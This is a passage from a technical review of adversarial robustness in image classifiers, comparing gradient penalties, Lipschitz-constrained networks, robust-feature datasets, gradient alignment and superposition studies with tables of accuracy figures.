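| Swish | 0.5 | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 51.7% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 43.1% |
| Best tunable activation | 7 | 54.8% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 51.4% |

GELU is only slightly better than ReLU, which agrees with the small difference on ImageNet. But Swish, which is the same function as SiLU, is 3.3 percentage points worse than ReLU here, while it was 1.8 points better on ImageNet. The maximum second derivative cannot be the only thing that matters, since ELU has a higher value than GELU and is much less robust. Each result also comes from a single training run.

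Yu and colleagues explain the optimum through the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input, and they measured this Hessian in networks without adversarial training. Their results are therefore about which activations suit adversarial training, and the same range may not be best for a gradient penalty. GELU and SiLU lie far below that range and still worked well with the penalty on ImageNet.

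### The remaining gap

On ImageNet, the gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training grew with the attack budget, from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points at every budget up to 32/255. One would expect this pattern from a penalty that applies only at the original images, and the penalised model's gradient and curvature do grow faster on the way to an adversarial example, as described in the section on curvature. However, the comparison at small budgets may favour the penalty, because adversarial training used perturbations of 4/255, not smaller ones.

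Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to close the gap by applying their objective to perturbed images instead of the originals. Adding random noise raised robust accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. When they started from the adversarially trained model and applied the objective to images perturbed with PGD, robust accuracy reached 56.5%, just above the 56.1% of adversarial training alone. The location of the training points therefore seems to matter more than the penalty, although the second experiment also started from a more robust model.

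They also compared the gradients of the two models. The adversarially trained model had many more values very close to zero, almost all of them in the green colour channel. Penalising the green channel twice as heavily slightly reduced robust accuracy.

Generalisation may also explain part of the gap. A penalty acts on training images, and Srinivas and colleagues found that average gradient norms were more than ten times larger on test images, even in networks trained with a gradient penalty. Normalised curvature hardly differed between the two sets. They did not report the same comparison for adversarially trained networks, so it is unclear whether the gradient norms of those networks generalise better.

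### How smoothness penalties change features

A penalty on sensitivity can also change which patterns a network relies on. As we calculated in the first section, faint patterns require a steeper slope than bold ones, so the penalty may cause a network to drop the faint ones.

This effect is easiest to see in networks with a fixed limit on their Lipschitz constant. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) built such networks by preventing every layer from stretching its input. ReLU works badly under this restriction because a unit that switches off discards part of the gradient, and the other layers cannot stretch their inputs to compensate. They proved that if such a network uses ReLU or a similar activation and has a gradient norm of exactly 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values in small groups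 of units and loses no gradient because it changes only their order. They proved that networks with GroupSort can approximate any function within the Lipschitz limit.

They then trained MNIST classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1,000 for L∞ perturbations. The loss penalised any image for which the correct class did not outscore every other class by at least 100, or 300 in a second version. Together, these requirements set a minimum size for the patterns that the classifier can use. The difference between the scores for three and eight must change by at least 200 between an image of a three and an image of an eight, because the correct score must lead by at least 100 on each. Each score can change by at most 1,000 times the largest change to any pixel value, so the images must differ by at least 0.1 in some pixel. In the second version, the minimum is 0.3. A pattern that shifts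 every pixel by 0.01 is too small to produce the required lead, however reliably it predicts the digit.

These networks resisted a 200-step PGD attack even though they were trained without adversarial examples. They did better at large perturbation budgets than a PGD-trained network of the same architecture, although Anil and colleagues expected a larger convolutional network to benefit more from PGD training. The networks' Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound, so their margins also guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

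The Lipschitz constraint also changed the input gradients, which looked like noise in a standard MNIST network but showed recognisable strokes of the digits in a constrained one. Tsipras and colleagues had described such interpretable gradients in adversarially trained networks, and here they appeared without adversarial training. The evidence consists of gradient pictures for five test images, from a network with an L2 constraint, whereas the robustness tests used an L∞ constraint.

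Similar signs appear in the other experiments. On SVHN, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the perturbations that fooled a CURE network made a digit resemble one from another class. On ImageNet, the gradients of the model trained with the gradient penalty follow edges about as closely as those of the adversarially trained model. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training. Both models may have lost many of the same faint but useful patterns, though similar losses of accuracy could have other causes. These experiments show that penalising sensitivity can produce most of the robustness of adversarial training, but they do not show that smoothness does so independently of the features, because none of them held the features fixed while changing the smoothness.

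## Experiments that change features without penalising sensitivity

Adversarial training may smooth a network only because it makes the network stop relying on brittle patterns. To test this, researchers have changed the training images, or the direction of the input gradient, without penalising the gradient's size. Some of the resulting networks were much more robust. But the main results rarely include a measure of smoothness, so they cannot show that changing the features improves robustness independently of smoothness.

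### Brittle patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard networks are fragile because they learn real but brittle patterns. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature is any function f of the image, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

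and robust if it remains useful when an attacker chooses the perturbation:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Unlike standard training, which encourages a network to use every useful feature, adversarial training encourages it to use only those that remain useful under attack. If the network stops using the others, its gradient with respect to the input should shrink, because detecting faint patterns requires the output to change sharply in response to small changes in the input.

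Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian classes with opposite means. Under standard training, the weight on each input is its mean divided by its variance. For small L2 budgets, and a slightly simplified attack, they proved that adversarial training keeps the means but replaces each variance v with

v/2 + a + √(av + v²/4)

where a grows with the budget. Suppose the first input has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Each is equally good at predicting the label on its own.

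| | Standard training | Adversarial training (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on first input | 1 | 0.84 |
| Weight on second input | 10 | 0.73 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Distance from class mean to boundary | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 92% | 86% |

The gradient norm falls ninefold, almost entirely because the classifier relies less on the second input. The change in features and the fall in slope are inseparable here, as they were in the earlier linear model with one strong feature and many weak ones.

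### Training on images built from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues next changed the data but not the training method. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, then used it to build a replacement for every training image x. They started from a different training image, chosen at random regardless of class. They altered its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent so that it produced activations similar to those of x in the ResNet-50's last hidden layer. They then gave the altered image the label of x.

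The replacement contains the patterns that the robust network detects in x. Most of its other patterns come from the random starting image, so they do not help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on such images in the standard way and tested them on the original test set:

| Training method and images | Unaltered | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
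| Standard, images built from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, the same but starting from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Standard, images built from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Standard training on the new images reached 58% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved at a distance of 0.25, and up to 41% at 0.5. The same procedure with a standard network produced almost no robustness, so the artificial images alone do not explain the result. Weak attacks are also an unlikely explanation, although AutoAttack did not yet exist to test this. Raising the PGD steps to as many as 2,500 and trying a second attack loss lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

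Part of the remaining gap comes from the difference between the constructed images and ordinary ones. At a distance of 0.25, the network had 77.3% robust accuracy on its training images and 62.5% on new images built in the same way, but only 48.3% on ordinary test images.

Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset to test whether brittle patterns predict labels. They used a standard network to perturb each CIFAR-10 image slightly towards a random class, then labelled it as that class. The labels look random to a person, but a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When every class instead had a fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was 43.7%.

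### What else the new images may carry

The robust dataset supports the feature account because the training objective included no attacks and no penalty on sensitivity. But a robust network produced the images, so they may contain information about that network beyond which features it uses. Ilyas and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They got the same results with different architectures, so the images do not merely encode one network's weights.

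The images could still pass on some of the robust network's smoothness. Its hidden layer changes little for a given change in the pixels, so gradient descent had to change the pixels a lot to turn one image's representation into another's. The new network therefore trains on examples in which large patterns determine the class.

Traces of the starting images may also affect the network's smoothness. They put faint patterns from every class into images with unrelated labels, so a network that responds steeply to those patterns will make errors on its training data. Training with random noise has a similar effect. In linear regression with squared error, adding independent noise of variance s² to an input with weight w adds s²w² to the expected loss, which penalises the squared slope. Changing the data can therefore act as a smoothness penalty even when the training objective doesn't include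 one.

Ilyas and colleagues did not report gradient norms, curvature or Lipschitz estimates for these networks, but some smoothing must have taken place. If a network withstands every perturbation of size 0.25, its logit margin stays above zero over that distance, so the margin's average rate of decrease in any direction is less than its value at the image divided by 0.25. The new network appears to withstand all such perturbations on 48% of test images, compared with 4.5% for the standard one. These figures don't show whether the gradient at the image itself, the curvature or the steepest slope nearby changed.

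### Bugs and mixed features

Some adversarial examples may not involve features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. A network could in principle remove its bugs by smoothing its decision boundary, without losing any useful pattern.

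Gabriel Goh pointed out that the definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers mixtures of a robust feature and a useless, brittle one. For example, suppose a feature is the sum of a bold pattern that predicts the label and a faint pattern unrelated to the label. The feature is useful, but an attacker who controls the faint pattern can reverse it. A network could become robust by dropping the faint pattern, without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such mixtures cannot explain the results on their mislabelled dataset, because a network that learned only the useless part would fail on ordinary images.

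### Training gradients to follow edges

Input gradients offer a more direct way to influence which parts of an image a network responds to. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how strongly these gradients follow edges in ImageNet photographs. They computed edge strength at each pixel from the horizontal and vertical changes in the image. They then correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithms of the saliency map and the loss gradient separately. The saliency map gives the largest absolute gradient of a class score across the three colour channels.

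| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Saliency and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

The standard model's gradients tend to be largest in flat regions of the image, while those of both robust models are largest near edges. The gradient-norm penalty has no term for edges, so penalising gradient size alone can produce this alignment.

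The last row tests the reverse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network on unaltered images with an extra loss of

1 − cos(∇z_t, edge map)

where z_t is the score of a class t that they sampled according to the network's own predictions. This loss controls only the gradient's direction, not its length. The network reached 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, which they take as significant evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. In the earlier ranking of 38 models, gradient structure could have been a by-product of adversarial training, but here the training imposed it directly.

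However, the strength of the alignment does not determine robustness. The edge-trained model has the highest saliency correlation but is much less robust than the other two aligned models. Its loss gradient also follows edges less closely than theirs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not get good results when they applied the edge loss to the loss gradient or the saliency map instead, so the exact form of the objective seems to matter.

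One possible reason is that this objective smooths the logit margin indirectly. The edge map is the same for every class, so the loss pushes the gradients of different class scores in the same direction. If two gradients have length a and the cosine between them is c, the length of their difference is

a√(2 − 2c)

Raising c from 0 to 0.9 shortens the difference from 1.41a to 0.45a without making either gradient smaller. This difference is the gradient gap from the section on input gradients. The comparison of the four models does not include the gradient gap, curvature or a Lipschitz estimate, so it does not show whether edge training works through features or through a smoother margin.

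### Aligning gradients with images of each class

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) used a different target for each class. They trained on unaltered images with the objective

L(x, y) + λ Σ_t [ 1 − cos(∇z_t(x), g_t(x)) ]

where g_t(x) is a direction that should make the image look more like class t. The simplest choice is g_t(x) = r_t − x, which points from the image x to a representative r_t of the class. They tried a single training image, the average image of the class and the nearest image from a limited sample as representatives. They also took directions from diffusion models, image generators that learn how to turn noise into realistic pictures.

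Ganz and colleagues report robustness comparable to adversarial training, and better results when data were scarce or they trained vision transformers from scratch. Networks with better-aligned gradients were more robust, and adding the objective to adversarial training or TRADES improved robustness further. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the method brought only small benefits on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

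The objective leaves out the gradient norm on purpose, but this does not guarantee that smoothness stays the same. Suppose a network matches the direction r_t − x perfectly at every point, with the class average as r_t. Each score can then depend only on the distance from x to r_t. A simple example is

z_t(x) = −(k/2)‖x − r_t‖²

whose gradient is k(r_t − x). The difference between two such scores is linear in x, so the logit margin against any one rival class has no curvature at all. Real networks match the target only roughly and at the training images, but better alignment could still bring lower curvature with it. To isolate the effect of features, one would have to compare networks with different alignment but the same curvature and the same ratio of logit margin to slope.

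### Why smooth networks have aligned gradients

Alignment also appears in networks whose robustness comes from smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, which limits how quickly the output can change as the image changes. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found aligned gradients in such classifiers.

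Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. At any image, one can split the gradient g into a part along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. Small random noise with variance σ² per pixel changes the output by an expected squared amount of σ²‖g‖². The noise at right angles to the surface accounts for σ²‖g_off‖² of this, a share of

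‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

A low share means that the network is relatively insensitive to noise that moves the image off the surface. It also means that the gradient lies mostly along the surface, so it points towards other realistic images. The two properties are equivalent for very small noise.

A smoothness penalty discourages slope in every direction, but some slope along the surface is needed to tell the training images apart. Slope off the surface can be reduced with less effect on that ability. If the gradient's component along the surface has length 1 and its component off the surface shrinks from 10 to 0.5, the gradient norm falls from 10.0 to 1.1, and the off-surface share of the squared norm falls from 99% to 20%. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks trained with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or PGD were more robust off the surface than along it, and that this relative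 robustness correlated well with the alignment of the gradients.

They also distinguish the parts of an image that determine its class, such as a bird, from those that do not, such as the background. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradients lie only along changes to the informative parts. A smoother network could therefore come to rely on more meaningful features without being explicitly trained to. But the share of a gradient that lies along these changes does not depend on the gradient's length, so two networks with equally aligned gradients can differ greatly in slope.

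### Features that share dimensions

Other work studies how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which researchers call interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that a small model's vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, but left open whether this holds for real networks.

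Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their synthetic task, each input gives evidence for one class, and a linear network must name the class with the most evidence after squeezing the inputs through a narrow layer. Suppose there are seven classes, and an input has one unit of evidence for a single class:

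| | Seven dimensions, no overlap | Two dimensions, directions evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 0.38 |
| L2 norm of the margin's gradient | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Without overlap, the network's boundary lies exactly where the correct answer changes, so there are no adversarial examples. In the two-dimensional layer, evidence for unrelated classes also shifts the scores, and a much smaller perturbation is enough to change the network's answer. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

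This complicates the division into robust and non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust when the network stores it separately and brittle when it overlaps with others. A network might then become robust by rearranging its features instead of dropping any. As the table shows, the rearrangement also changes the ratio of logit margin to slope, so features and smoothness change together even in this model. They show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not show that it is necessary, and they leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work.

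Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied that effect in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They varied how often each feature was zero, because models store more features when few are active at once. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped when the model arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training on an equal mix of original and attacked inputs reduced superposition at a given level of sparsity. In the pair of models they compared in detail, average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

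This result about features is also a measurement of slope. When output j is active, its derivative with respect to input i is entry (j, i) of WᵀW, the same matrix used to measure interference. Halving the interference therefore halves the average slope between different features. In this model, superposition cannot fall in this way without changing the input–output Jacobian.

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ImageNet ResNet-18 networks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and found lower reconstruction error in the more robust networks. They suggest that this is because those networks have less superposition. However, activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly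 in a real network, and they did not relate the reconstruction error to gradient norms or curvature.

### A toy model with 70 brittle features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to test which features adversarial training removes. Of the 100 input features, Elimadi multiplied 30 by 6.0 to make them "robust" and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them "non-robust". At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard model dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

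The result is clean partly because of the experiment's design. The attack budget was 10% of the average size of an input, and the large features account for almost all of that size. At a sparsity of 0.9, this gives a budget of about 0.9, while an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19. The budget is therefore several times what the attack needs to erase or imitate such a feature. Dropping the feature also adds little to the model's error, because a feature 30 times smaller contributes roughly 900 times less to the squared error.

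The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means that a feature is faint, rather than that it predicts a class but is easy to reverse. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and selected the sparsity range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The paper does not report a separate measure of smoothness, but dropping a feature also removes nearly all of the model's slope with respect to that input. The experiment therefore shows which features adversarial training removes from this model, but not what removing them would do if the slope stayed the same.

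### How much of image space belongs to a class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), compares trained networks using a different geometric measure. For each class, Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially.

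On CIFAR-10, the samples from a standard network varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, and those from the most robust networks varied in about 250. Natural images of one class varied in only about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had confident regions that had fewer dimensions and were farther from the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these regions have about as few dimensions as the corresponding sets of natural images.

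The number of dimensions and the distance are not independent pieces of evidence. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting image, the resulting sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction. A high number of dimensions may therefore partly reflect how little the image had to change, which depends on the network's slope.

Output scale also affects the size of the confident region. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on test images they classify correctly, compared with at least 95% for many standard networks. A 90% threshold is therefore much harder for a robust network to reach. Multiplying its logits by a constant above 1 would enlarge the confident region without changing any predictions. The main comparison does not include gradient norms, curvature or Lipschitz estimates, which could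 help separate these effects.

A network can also gain considerable robustness while its confident regions remain high-dimensional. One adversarially trained network in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 43.2%, yet the dimension of its confident regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.
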